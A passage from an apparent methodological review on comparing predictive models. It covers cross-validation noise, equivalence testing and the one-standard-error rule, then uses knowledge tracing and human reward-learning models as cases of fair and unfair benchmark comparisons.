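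Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the size of the problem in simulations. He trained a linear classifier on artificial data that allowed 75% accuracy, then compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Ninety per cent of the errors fell within these approximate limits:

| Sample size | Error in cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
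| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

If 100 cases were independent successes and failures, chance would explain an error of only ±7 points in measured accuracy. Error bars based on the spread between folds were too narrow, at best about 0.7 times the correct width. These figures apply to the accuracy of one model, and the gap between two models tested on the same cases usually varies less.

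With very small samples, a cross-validated score may be almost useless. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment with tumour data from 295 breast cancer patients. The researchers repeatedly drew 50 patients, trained a classifier and estimated its error by cross-validation, then measured its error on the other 245. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated and measured errors were almost unrelated.

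Some of the variation is easy to average out. *Estimating misclassification error* advises repeating cross-validation 10 to 30 times with different splits. Researchers can also train a network several times from different starting weights. Each of NEAR's scores comes from three such runs, which still leaves a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations around the mean. Repeating cross-validation or training doesn't add participants, so it can't reduce the 1.4-point half-width in the example with 20 people.

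Averaging doesn't remove the bias from choosing settings on the test data either. Suppose ten versions of a network are equally good and each test score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 would be about 2.5 points too high. This bias can favour either side of a comparison, since a search for short programs may also try hundreds of candidates.

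Varoquaux demonstrated the effect with brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every second session, so no method should have scored above 50%, and then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. The best score was 52% with all 12 sessions, 57% with six and 71% with four.

Researchers can avoid inflated scores by choosing settings without using the test data. Nested cross-validation does this by running a second, inner cross-validation within each training set to choose the settings, and using the outer test fold only for the final score. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* tested several procedures on pure noise. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set gave chance-level accuracy at every sample size, whereas procedures that mixed training and test data gave scores above chance. Nesting removes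 this bias, but the score from a small test set is still noisy.

### When leave-one-out comparisons mislead

Many psychologists fit Bayesian models, which give a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best value. They often compare these models using leave-one-out cross-validation. For each observation, they fit each model to all the others and record the log probability it gives the one left out. They then add up the differences in log probability between two models and use the spread of those differences to calculate a standard error for the total.

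In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) examined when this standard error can be trusted. They simulated data with 16 to 1,024 observations and compared two regression models, one with an extra predictor. For each setting, they generated 2,000 datasets and used thousands more to determine which model really predicted better. The uncertainty estimate was unreliable when the models made nearly the same predictions, when the data contained outliers that the models could not explain, and when there were few observations, say under 100.

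Models with nearly identical predictions are the most relevant case for a claimed tie. When the larger model's extra predictor had no real effect, the standard error was usually too small, and leave-one-out tended to favour the larger model in the datasets where it was worse. This happens because a useless predictor can seem to help by chance. If its estimated effect is two standard errors from zero in a large sample, leave-one-out puts the larger model ahead by about 1 unit of total log-likelihood. On an equally large set of new data, that model would fall behind by about 2 units, because it relies on an effect that doesn't exist.

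The errors stayed lopsided in larger samples when one model contained the other, as when a researcher adds perseveration to Q-learning for people who do not perseverate. They became less lopsided when neither model contained the other. Sivula and colleagues point out that a wrong choice between such similar models reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. The mistake matters more to a psychologist who wants to know whether people perseverate.

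In the simulations with an outlier, one observation lay about 20 standard deviations from where it should have been. This could make the difference between the models look larger or smaller, or even reverse it. Choice data can contain similar cases. If a model gives a choice a probability of 0.0001 and the person makes it, perhaps by pressing the wrong button, that trial alone adds 0.06 to the model's average NLL over 150 trials. Sivula and colleagues advise checking and improving the models before comparing them.

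The method worked well in less extreme conditions. With 128 observations and a moderate real effect, its stated uncertainty was about right, and ten-fold cross-validation behaved much like leave-one-out. Sivula and colleagues did not test leaving out a whole group at a time, such as all of one participant's trials. They expect that if this version scores each group's data jointly, the number of groups will matter more than the number of observations. By that count, Katahira's laboratory experiment has only 20 observations, far below 100.

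### Why a non-significant gap is not parity

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true gap were zero. A non-significant result means only that they would not be. The gap may be tiny, or the experiment may be too small to detect a large one. If 300 trials give a 2-point gap in the network's favor with a half-width of 3.6, the data are compatible with the small model being anywhere from 1.6 points better than the network to 5.6 points worse.

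Researchers very often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Likewise, the non-significant difference between the programs and the GRU that Kasenberg and colleagues found for rats choosing between two options does not by itself show that the two are equally accurate.

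An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is large enough to matter and asks whether the data rule this out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests. For a comparison of models, it works as follows:

1. Choose the margin before looking at the results. A later section discusses how to choose it; here it is 1 point.
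2. Calculate each participant's gap (the network's accuracy minus the small model's), then the mean gap and its standard error.
3. Test whether the gap is below +1, by dividing (mean gap − 1) by the standard error. The result must be far enough below zero to be significant at the one-sided 5% level.
4. Test whether the gap is above −1, by dividing (mean gap + 1) by the standard error. The result must be far enough above zero.
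5. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

Lakens notes that combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. The table shows an example of each, in which participants' gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points.

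| Participants | Mean gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | −1.10 to 1.70 | −0.86 to 1.46 | Undecided |
| 80 | 0.3 | −0.37 to 0.97 | −0.26 to 0.86 | Equivalent, no significant gap |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.49 | 0.14 to 0.46 | Equivalent, with a significant gap |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.60 to 3.40 | 0.84 to 3.16 | Significant gap, not equivalent |

The gap is the same in the first two rows and significant in neither, but only the larger experiment shows parity. With 1,000 participants, the network is reliably better, but by less than the margin. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends stating the margin prominently and justifying it, since the conclusion depends on it.

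An equivalence test is reliable only if its standard error is accurate. If the error bars in the second row were 0.7 times the correct width, as in Varoquaux's best case, the corrected 90% interval would reach 1.10 and the test would no longer support equivalence.

### Non-inferiority and the number of participants

Someone recommending the small model only needs to show that it loses to the network by less than the margin. This is called a non-inferiority test, and it uses only step 3. There is no need to show that the network is no worse, because nobody would object if the small model won.

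Lakens gives a formula for the sample size of an equivalence test. Adapted to one gap per participant, and assuming that the true gap is zero, the approximate numbers for an 80% chance of success are

equivalence: (1.645 + 1.282)² · (3 / 1)² ≈ 77 participants

non-inferiority: (1.645 + 0.842)² · (3 / 1)² ≈ 56 participants

The fraction is the standard deviation of the participants' gaps divided by the margin. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The other value is larger for equivalence because both tests must succeed, so each can have only a 10% chance of failing.

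These figures hold only if each participant completes enough trials to make trial noise negligible. With 150 trials each, the standard deviation of the measured gaps rises from 3 to about 4 points, and the required sample sizes rise to 134 and 97 participants. If its gaps varied this much, Katahira's online experiment, with 143 participants, would be just large enough, but the laboratory experiment, with 20, would be far too small.

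The required sample also grows quickly if the margin is stricter or the small model is truly slightly worse. With plenty of trials per person, showing equivalence within half a point takes about 308 participants. If the margin stays at 1 point but the small model is truly half a point worse, showing non-inferiority takes about 223 participants, compared with 56 if the models truly tie.

### The one-standard-error rule

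Many researchers use a quicker rule that doesn't require a margin. They cross-validate models of different complexity, find the one with the lowest error and estimate the standard error of that score from the spread between folds. They then choose the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, a 2021 study, traces the rule to work on choosing the size of decision trees.

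The rule is meant to prevent overfitting. Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cross validation for model selection*, argue that the main cause of overfitting in model selection is uncertainty in the scores. A model may score best by chance, and if it is also the more complex one, it may include effects that are not real. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) treats a version of the rule as a convention about the burden of proof, in which the less constrained method has to show a clear enough advantage. It adds that there is no principled reason for a threshold of exactly one standard error. A one-sided test at the 5% level would use about 1.6.

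*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule mainly with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The rule usually did better at identifying the right predictors but often did worse at prediction. On Boston house prices, choosing the model with the lowest cross-validated error gave better predictions than the rule did in only about 52% to 57% of random splits. In some simulations, the estimated standard error was 50% to 100% too high or too low.

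The rule can strongly favor simpler models. In one simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), applying it was equivalent to using only about 23% of the training data to choose the model.

The original rule also ignores that both models are scored on the same data, which makes their scores correlated. With 300 trials and 70% accuracy, the standard error of one model's score is 2.6 points, but the standard error of the paired gap in the first example is only 1.8. Yates and colleagues recommend a modified rule that accounts for this correlation. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) compared the two rules on the nuclear physics task of deciding how many resonances, or peaks, a set of measurements contained. The original rule gave far too few, while the modified rule came close to the true number.

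A more basic objection is that, even with the modification, the loss the rule allows depends on how noisy the experiment is. Under the original rule, a small model may lose by up to 2.6 points with 300 trials but by only 0.26 points with 30,000. A researcher who prefers simple models could therefore get the desired result by collecting less data. The rule is a reasonable way to choose a working model when the data don't clearly favor one, but it can't show that two models predict equally well.

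Suppose the mean gap is half a point in the network's favour, and the standard deviation between participants is again 3 points. With 20 participants, the standard error of the gap is 0.67, so the modified rule selects the small model. A non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin is inconclusive, because the 90% interval extends to 1.66. If the gap stays the same with 200 participants, the standard error is 0.21 and the rule selects the network. But the interval now ends at 0.85, so the larger experiment shows that the small model loses by less than a point.

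## Whether the recurrent baseline had a fair test

The gap between two models' scores can be many times its standard error simply because one model had better information, a more favorable scoring rule or more tuning. The best-documented case is in knowledge tracing, the task of predicting whether a student using tutoring software will answer the next exercise correctly. In 2015 a recurrent network seemed to beat the standard interpretable model by a huge margin. Other researchers then traced most of that margin to the scoring, the data and one assumption missing from the simple model, though some of their own comparisons were unfair to the network.

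### Two models of a student

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson proposed in 1994, models each skill separately. At any moment the student either has mastered the skill or has not, and the model infers which from the answers. It has four parameters per skill:

- the probability that the student had mastered the skill before the first exercise
- the probability of learning it from one exercise
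- the probability of guessing correctly without mastery
- the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer despite mastery

Suppose a student has a 0.4 probability of having already mastered the skill, a 0.1 probability of answering wrongly despite mastery, a 0.2 probability of guessing correctly without it, and a 0.1 probability of learning the skill from each exercise. The model predicts a correct first answer with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the answer is correct, Bayes' rule raises the probability of mastery to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the chance of having learned from the exercise raises it to 0.775. The next prediction is then 0.74. If the answer is wrong, the same two steps lower the probability of mastery to 0.17 and the next prediction to 0.32.

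Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) uses a single LSTM for all skills. After each exercise, the network receives the exercise's label and whether the answer was correct, then predicts the probability of success for every label. For a course with 50 skills, *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) reports 200 parameters for Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) and about 250,000 for DKT.

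The network can also use students' performance on earlier skills to predict their first attempt at a new one, whereas BKT makes the same prediction for every student. Khajah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between students' accuracy on earlier skills and on the next one. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) followed up an earlier finding that deep models owed part of their lead to these first attempts. In newer data, they found that performance varied with the stage of practice and the type of problem.

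### Where the 25% gain came from

Piech and colleagues introduced DKT in 2015 and reported an AUC of 0.86 on data from Assistments, an online mathematics tutor. They announced a 25% gain over the best previous result, which was 0.69, and gave BKT's score as 0.67.

When Khajah and colleagues ran BKT on the same data, it scored 0.73. The difference probably comes from how the AUC was computed across skills. Piech and colleagues' code pooled all the answers when it scored the network, but one can also compute an AUC for each skill and take the average. When Khajah and colleagues averaged, BKT scored close to 0.67.

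A model's AUC can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed for each skill and averaged or computed on all answers pooled together. Suppose students answer 90 of 100 exercises correctly on an easy skill and 30 of 100 on a hard one. A model that predicts 0.9 for every easy exercise and 0.3 for every hard one cannot rank the answers within either skill, so its average AUC over the two skills is 0.5. Its pooled AUC is 0.81, because it ranks correct answers on the easy skill above wrong answers on the hard one.

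Khajah and colleagues estimate that the scoring accounts for 31.6% of the difference between 0.67 and 0.86, and that forgetting accounts for another 50.6%. Standard BKT assumes that a student who has mastered a skill never loses it, so its predictions fall slowly when a good student starts to fail. Suppose a student gives five correct answers and then three wrong ones. With the parameters above, BKT still predicts that the next answer will be correct with probability 0.80. Allowing a 10% chance of forgetting after each exercise lowers the prediction to 0.29. Adding forgetting raised BKT's score on Assistments to 0.83.

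Khajah and colleagues also let the guess and slip probabilities depend on each student's general ability, and let the model regroup exercises into skills. None of these extensions was new, and the added parameters still have psychological meaning. The team compared the fully extended BKT with DKT on four datasets.

| Dataset | Extended BKT, AUC | DKT, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Assistments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
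| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Engineering statics | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish exercises | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They call the two models indistinguishable on average, but each clearly wins on one dataset, and BKT's win is on simulated data. For the three real datasets, they split the students into training and test sets only once, so the two differences of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

### Answers hidden in the data

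The network's 0.86 was too high. In the Assistments file, an answer to a two-skill exercise takes up two rows, one per skill, with the same result in both. A network that reads the rows in order sees the result in the first row before predicting it in the second. BKT normally gains nothing from this because it models each skill separately. Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016), in *Back to the basics*, reproduced DKT's published score with the repeated rows in place. When they removed those rows, the network lost its advantage.

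The leak is easy to detect. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) found that 176,103 of the 459,208 rows with a skill label were repeats. When they used a student's accuracy over the previous ten rows as the only predictor, the AUC was 0.674 on the first copies and 0.965 on the repeats.

The repeated rows may also have affected the corrected comparison. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues tested both models on a smaller version of the Assistments data in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020). Extended BKT scored 0.759 and DKT 0.757, far below the earlier 0.83 and 0.86. Khajah and colleagues had used Piech and colleagues' version of the data, so their 0.83 was probably inflated too, although it isn't obvious how a model that separates skills would benefit from the repeated rows. The 50.6% that Khajah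 and colleagues attribute to forgetting is therefore uncertain.

Removing repeated rows doesn't close every leak. Many networks process an exercise with several skills as several steps in a row. If the test reveals the result of one step before the network predicts the next, the network has again been given the answer it is meant to predict. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *pyKT*, scored ten networks with and without this leak. The leak raised DKT's AUC from 0.742 to 0.826 on Assistments and from 0.815 to 0.922 on an algebra dataset. On two datasets where nearly every exercise has one skill, it added less than 0.01 to any network's score.

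Leaks can also change the ranking, since some models benefit from them more than others. On the algebra data, SAINT, an attention-based network, gained 0.239 from the leak, more than twice as much as DKT. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (2025) warns that researchers can choose the wrong model if they remove the leak from the final test but not from validation.

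A leak can remain in published code for years. Liu and colleagues discovered that the original code for the ATKT network used future answers. *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on Assistments data from 2015 of 0.807 for the original version and 0.721 for a corrected one. All the other networks in its table score between 0.70 and 0.73.

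### Which model leads, and on how much data

Gervet and colleagues compared DKT with several simpler models on nine datasets. The strongest simple model was a logistic regression that adds up terms for the student's ability, the exercise's difficulty, and the numbers of earlier correct and wrong answers, both overall and on the skills involved. Every term has a clear meaning, so the model is interpretable, but it is not compact, because each exercise has its own difficulty term and one dataset has 173,113 exercises.

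| Dataset | Answers | Median students per exercise | Logistic regression, AUC | DKT, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 2005 | 607,025 | 1 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 1,817,476 | 4 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Assistments 2009 | 278,868 | 10 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| Assistments 2012 | 2,711,602 | 22 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| Assistments 2017 | 934,638 | 90 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| Engineering statics | 189,297 | 136 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
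| Squirrel AI | 6,003,641 | 137 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Spanish | 578,726 | 178 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Assistments 2015 | 658,887 | not available | 0.702 | 0.731 |

Logistic regression performed best on four datasets and DKT on five. Extended BKT was often competitive with logistic regression, but it took days to train and did not finish on the large datasets.

The number of students who attempted each exercise is a better predictor of which model will win than the total number of answers. With only a few students per exercise, DKT overfits. The total number of answers is a poor predictor, since DKT wins on the statics data, the smallest dataset, but loses on Bridge to Algebra, which has almost ten times as many answers.

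The Spanish data are an exception, probably because the student records are so long, with a median of 2,924 answers. DKT stopped improving after about 1,000 answers from a student, while logistic regression, which keeps a running count, continued to improve.

The largest gap, on Assistments 2017, depends partly on how the data were prepared. That dataset includes repeated attempts at the same exercise, which the logistic regression was not designed for. When Gervet and colleagues kept only first attempts, the network's lead shrank from 0.056 to 0.016. *Do we need to go Deep?* (2021) describes the deep models' improvements in this comparison as too small to be significant.

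Attention-based networks now perform best among the neural models. They weight a student's earlier answers by relevance instead of carrying everything forward in a state. Liu and colleagues tuned their networks extensively and found that AKT, which is attention-based, was the best on nearly every dataset. Most of the other networks published after DKT did not beat it. In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.766 for DKT, 0.800 for AKT and 0.801 for simpleKT, a simplified relative of AKT, on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) reports that specialised models of this kind outperform large language models at the task.

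But AKT also learns a difficulty for each exercise, which DKT in its usual form does not. On the 2015 Assistments data, which don't identify individual exercises, Jiang and colleagues found that AKT scored 0.726 and DKT 0.727. At least part of AKT's lead on other datasets may therefore come from knowing which exercise a student is answering.

Neither benchmark includes BKT or a logistic regression, so they don't show how much more accurate the best networks are than the best interpretable models. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* reports that logistic models can be more accurate than deep learning if a computer searches for their features. Which kind of model is more accurate may depend on the dataset, as it did in 2020.

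### Same inputs, different models

Padi and colleagues tested directly whether the gaps come from the information a model receives or from the type of model. An ensemble of decision trees predicted students' answers from 13 features, including the difficulty of the exercise and the time since the student last practised the skill. It had an AUC of 0.786 on Assistments 2009 and 0.777 on Assistments 2012. DKT, which received only skill labels and results, scored 0.720 and 0.700.

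Padi and colleagues then restricted the trees to features that can be calculated from DKT's inputs, and the trees' scores fell to 0.717 and 0.697, almost the same as DKT's. They withdrew an earlier claim that the trees had an advantage of 7.7 to 9.7 points. They also don't consider an ensemble of several hundred trees interpretable, so this result shows the effect of information, not an advantage for a readable model.

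One of the 13 features was the time the student took to give the answer being predicted. A tutoring program can't know this in advance. Without it, the trees scored 0.775 and 0.771.

### When the network gets the worse test

Critics of DKT sometimes put the network at a disadvantage. Wilson and colleagues compared it with item response theory, which in its simplest form predicts success from the student's ability minus the exercise's difficulty. Item response models matched or beat DKT on all three datasets. But they received the identity of each exercise, while DKT received only the skill or template behind it. On two of the datasets, training the network on individual exercises required too much computation. Wilson and colleagues also say that computing demands limited their search for good settings.

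Implementation details can decide which model wins. DKT can give one probability per skill or one per exercise, and most earlier studies chose skills. In Gervet and colleagues' tests, switching from skills to exercises raised DKT's AUC from 0.774 to 0.829 on the statics data and from 0.704 to 0.772 on the Squirrel AI data. Logistic regression scored 0.819 and 0.765, so DKT would have lost on both datasets with per-skill outputs.

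Vie and Kashima's *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (2023) isolates what recurrence contributes by adding one term to a logistic regression that already has terms for the exercise, the skills, and past successes and failures. The added term is a number that a GRU computes from the student's history.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, AUC | Same terms plus GRU, AUC | Usual DKT, AUC |
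|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 536 students | 0.918 | 0.944 | 0.844 |
| Assistments 2009 | 0.748 | 0.726 | 0.701 |
| Berkeley online course | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.751 |

The middle column shows that recurrence helps on the fractions data once the network gets the same terms as the regression. The first and last columns alone would suggest that the recurrent network has no advantage. The fractions dataset has only 10,720 answers, but all 536 students attempted every exercise, so it has more students per exercise than any dataset in Gervet and colleagues' table.

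In the Assistments row, the combined model scores lower than the logistic regression, even though it reduces to that regression when the GRU's term is zero. It must therefore have overfitted or trained badly.

Poor tuning can produce the same error. Padi and colleagues used one standard configuration for all their networks, and AKT scored 0.703 on Assistments 2009, below DKT's 0.720. Liu and colleagues tuned their networks extensively, and AKT scored 0.785 on data from the same year, above DKT's 0.754. The two groups prepared the data differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the reversed ranking suggests that the untuned AKT was far from its best. Padi and colleagues acknowledge that tuned networks might do better and don't claim that their trees are superior.

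Researchers who study reward learning face the same risk, usually with much less data. Ji-An and colleagues' networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject. With fewer trials, equal accuracy may only mean that the network had too little data to learn from.

### What a learning curve reveals

A learning curve shows how a model's held-out score changes with the amount of training data. To compare the two models this way, a researcher trains both on, say, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training participants, and scores every version on the same test participants. Gervet and colleagues did this with the Squirrel AI data. Logistic regression scored higher with fewer than about a million answers, and DKT did with more. A study with a million answers would therefore have found a tie that did not hold for smaller or larger samples.

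Suppose a reward-learning experiment gives these negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), where lower is better:

| Training participants | Q-learning | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.560 | 0.640 |
| 50 | 0.556 | 0.595 |
| 100 | 0.555 | 0.570 |
| 200 | 0.555 | 0.555 |

The models tie exactly with all 200 participants, but going from 100 to 200 improved the network by 0.015 and Q-learning not at all. If the network's gains keep shrinking at about the same rate, it would be roughly 0.01 ahead with 400 participants. The tie therefore depends more on the size of the experiment than on how well Q-learning describes the participants. If both curves had been flat between 100 and 200, the tie would be much better evidence that the network had learned nothing beyond what Q-learning captures.

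A flat curve doesn't prove that the network has reached the noise ceiling. A version of DKT that predicts only one probability per skill may level off early because it can't distinguish exercises within a skill, however much data it is trained on. Bad settings can also make the curve level off early. It therefore also helps to plot the validation score against the number of passes through the data. If that score is still improving when training stops, the network is undertrained.

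Another check is to train the network on choices simulated from the fitted simple model, with the same number of participants and trials as in the real experiment. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, tested their networks on simulated choices. If the network predicts the simulated choices clearly worse than the simple model does, it probably needs more data or better tuning. A tie on the real choices would then suggest that people do something the simple model misses.

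The length of each person's record can also change which model wins, even if the training data are the same. On the Squirrel AI data, DKT came close to its best performance after 10 answers from a new student, whereas logistic regression needed about 60. On the Spanish data, very long records favoured logistic regression.

### What a fair comparison has to report

Readers can judge a gap or a tie only if the paper gives enough detail about five things:

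- **Inputs.** The paper should list what each model receives on every trial and what it predicts. If the inputs differ, the researchers should add a version in which they match, as Padi and colleagues did.
- **Splits.** Both models need the same training and test participants, after the removal of repeated records. For tasks in which one answer can take up several rows, the test must hide the result until the model has predicted all of them.
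- **Scoring.** One program should score the saved predictions of both models. Accuracy alone is not enough, since always predicting success would be 88.8% accurate on Wilson and colleagues' version of Bridge to Algebra. Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, found that baselines with little or no predictive value sometimes beat deep models, especially on accuracy.
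- **Tuning.** The paper should state how many settings the researchers tried for each model and how they chose among them. Equal numbers don't guarantee equal treatment. Gervet and colleagues' logistic regression barely responded to its one setting, while DKT depended heavily on its dropout rate, which controls how many units the training randomly switches off.
- **Learning curves.** These should cover both models and extend to the full training set, so that readers can see whether the network was still improving when the data ran out.

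## Whether equal scores mean the same behaviour and the same mechanism

Two models can get the same score in a fair test and still describe different processes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out choices measures how well a model predicts the next choice given the person's whole record up to that point. It doesn't show whether the model would behave like a person if it did the task itself, or whether its fitted parameters are correct.

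In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein and colleagues built a series of models ranging from Q-learning to an unrestricted recurrent neural network (RNN). They found one that scored as well as the RNN, then compared the models' own behaviour with people's.

### From Q-learning to a recurrent network in steps

Participants chose among four options 150 times per block, and each choice paid between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average payoff drifted at random from trial to trial, with a slight pull towards 50. Payoffs differed between blocks, which made the data more varied and easier for networks to learn from. The dataset contains 617,871 valid choices by 862 people. Eckstein and colleagues fitted the models to data from 690 people, used another 86 to choose settings such as the number of units, and tested the models on the remaining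 86, who had completed 413 blocks in total.

The series starts from Best RL, one of 48 variants of Q-learning. Its six parameters cover the learning rate, the inverse temperature, forgetting, the starting value of each option, a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, and a constant added to each update. The researchers chose this variant because it scored best on the test participants, which gives it a small unfair advantage over the networks.

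Three hybrid models come next:

- **RL-ANN** has the same structure as Best RL, but small neural networks replace the equations. The network that updates an option's value receives only what Q-learning uses, the old value and the latest reward, and it can learn any rule for combining them.
- **Context-ANN** adds the current values of all four options to the inputs. A reward of 50 points can then have a different effect depending on whether the other options are worth 10 or 90.
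- **Memory-ANN** takes the values out of the inputs and gives the network its own internal state from the previous trial. This turns it into a small RNN that can store any feature of the past rewards.

Each hybrid has a second network for the effects of past choices, and the researchers extended this network in the same way. Memory-ANN still has much more structure than the unrestricted RNN. It applies the same rule to every option, and the values of unchosen options decay exponentially. The reward network receives no information about choices, the choice network receives none about rewards, and the model simply adds their outputs.

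| Model | Score on unseen participants | Approximate NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | 60.6% | 0.501 |
| RL-ANN | 60.8% | 0.498 |
| Context-ANN | 65.4% | 0.425 |
| Memory-ANN | 68.3% | 0.381 |
| Unrestricted RNN | 68.3% | 0.381 |

Eckstein and colleagues compute these scores as the exponential of minus the NLL, which gives normalised likelihood, although they describe the scores as percentages of correctly predicted choices. For a person who picks A over B with probability 0.7 on every trial, the best possible model predicts 70% of choices correctly but scores 54% on this measure. Guessing among four options scores 25%.

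### What Q-learning was missing

RL-ANN's lead of 0.2 points over Best RL was not significant (p = 0.12). This is more informative than the failure of another handwritten model, because RL-ANN can imitate every update rule that uses only the old value and the reward. For example, it could have learned to react more strongly to gains than to losses, or to ignore small rewards. After training, its rule was close to the linear rule of ordinary Q-learning. The argument depends on training having found nearly the best rule available, but a better rule would have to gain 7.5 points to match the RNN.

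The gap closed when the networks received more information about the past. Context-ANN gained 4.6 points over RL-ANN, and Memory-ANN gained another 2.9. Memory-ANN did not receive the values of the other options, or even the old value of the chosen one. Those values may therefore have helped Context-ANN mainly because they contain some information about earlier rewards. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people remember more about past rewards than one running value per option.

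Memory-ANN sets an option's new value directly from the reward, through an S-shaped curve, without calculating a prediction error. If two options valued at 50 and 90 each earned a reward of 70 points, they would end up with the same value as long as the internal state were the same. Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 would move them to 56 and 84.

The state changes the shape of the curve. Eckstein and colleagues broke the state down into components, the largest of which worked like a sensitivity to reward. It rose slightly after large rewards and fell after small ones, and when it was high, even small differences in reward produced large differences in value. Some of the other components depended on the last few rewards and some on the whole history. Earlier rewards could keep affecting how the model responded to a given reward for several dozen trials.

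The reward-sensitivity component also predicted people's response times, after adjustment for trial and block number. The researchers had not trained the model on these times, so this is independent evidence that the component corresponds to something in the participants.

What classical models lack may differ between tasks. In reversal learning, *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* found that Context-ANN predicted human and primate choices best among several variants. *Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Reveal Flexible Context-Dependent Information Processing in Reversal Learning* also found that Context-ANN outperformed classical models and reproduced how people behave around a reversal.

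Some of Memory-ANN's advantage may also come from adapting to differences between people, and the same may be true of Dezfouli and colleagues' LSTM. Eckstein and colleagues report further analyses showing that this adaptation doesn't account for their main results, but they accept that it may contribute.

The group's earlier work shows how such differences can distort a fitted rule. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to a public dataset from a four-option task. A free update rule did predict slightly better than Q-learning there, but oddly, it kept low-value options at a low value whatever reward they brought. They suggest that inattentive participants could have produced this, since people who ignore rewards earn little and also don't learn from what they earn. That model also had no separate part for repeating choices,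 and when a model lacks one mechanism, its other parts tend to compensate. RL-ANN, which does have a part for repeating choices, learned a nearly ordinary rule from the newer data.

### Letting the models do the task alone

When researchers calculate NLL, the model predicts each choice from what the person did on earlier trials, so a poor prediction doesn't affect the next trial. In a simulation, the model makes its own choices and receives the resulting rewards, so it has to produce whole sequences of behaviour. Dezfouli and colleagues used such simulations to study their LSTM. Eckstein and colleagues ran each fitted model on the same 4,134 blocks that people had completed.

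| Pattern | People | RL-ANN | Context-ANN | Memory-ANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a choice more often after its reward has risen | yes | no, the reverse | yes | yes |
| Average run of the same choice | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of cycles through all four options | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Compressibility of the choices | 1.73 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.74 |

The top row clearly conflicts with Q-learning. If one option gave 40 points and then 60, and another gave 80 and then 60, Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 and starting values of 50 would value them at 50.9 and 59.3. It favours the option whose reward fell, because the earlier 80 is still part of that option's running average. People were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. Best RL shows the same reversed pattern as RL-ANN.

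People often made long runs of one choice and then briefly checked all the options. A cycle is four trials in a row in which each option is chosen once, as in ABCD. Memory-ANN came closest to people's behaviour but still produced significantly fewer cycles, so even a model that matches the RNN's score can miss part of a known pattern.

The last row compares how much a standard compression algorithm shortens the choices with how much it shortens random sequences of the same length. A higher number means the choices contain more repeated patterns. Memory-ANN did not differ significantly from people on this measure or on run length.

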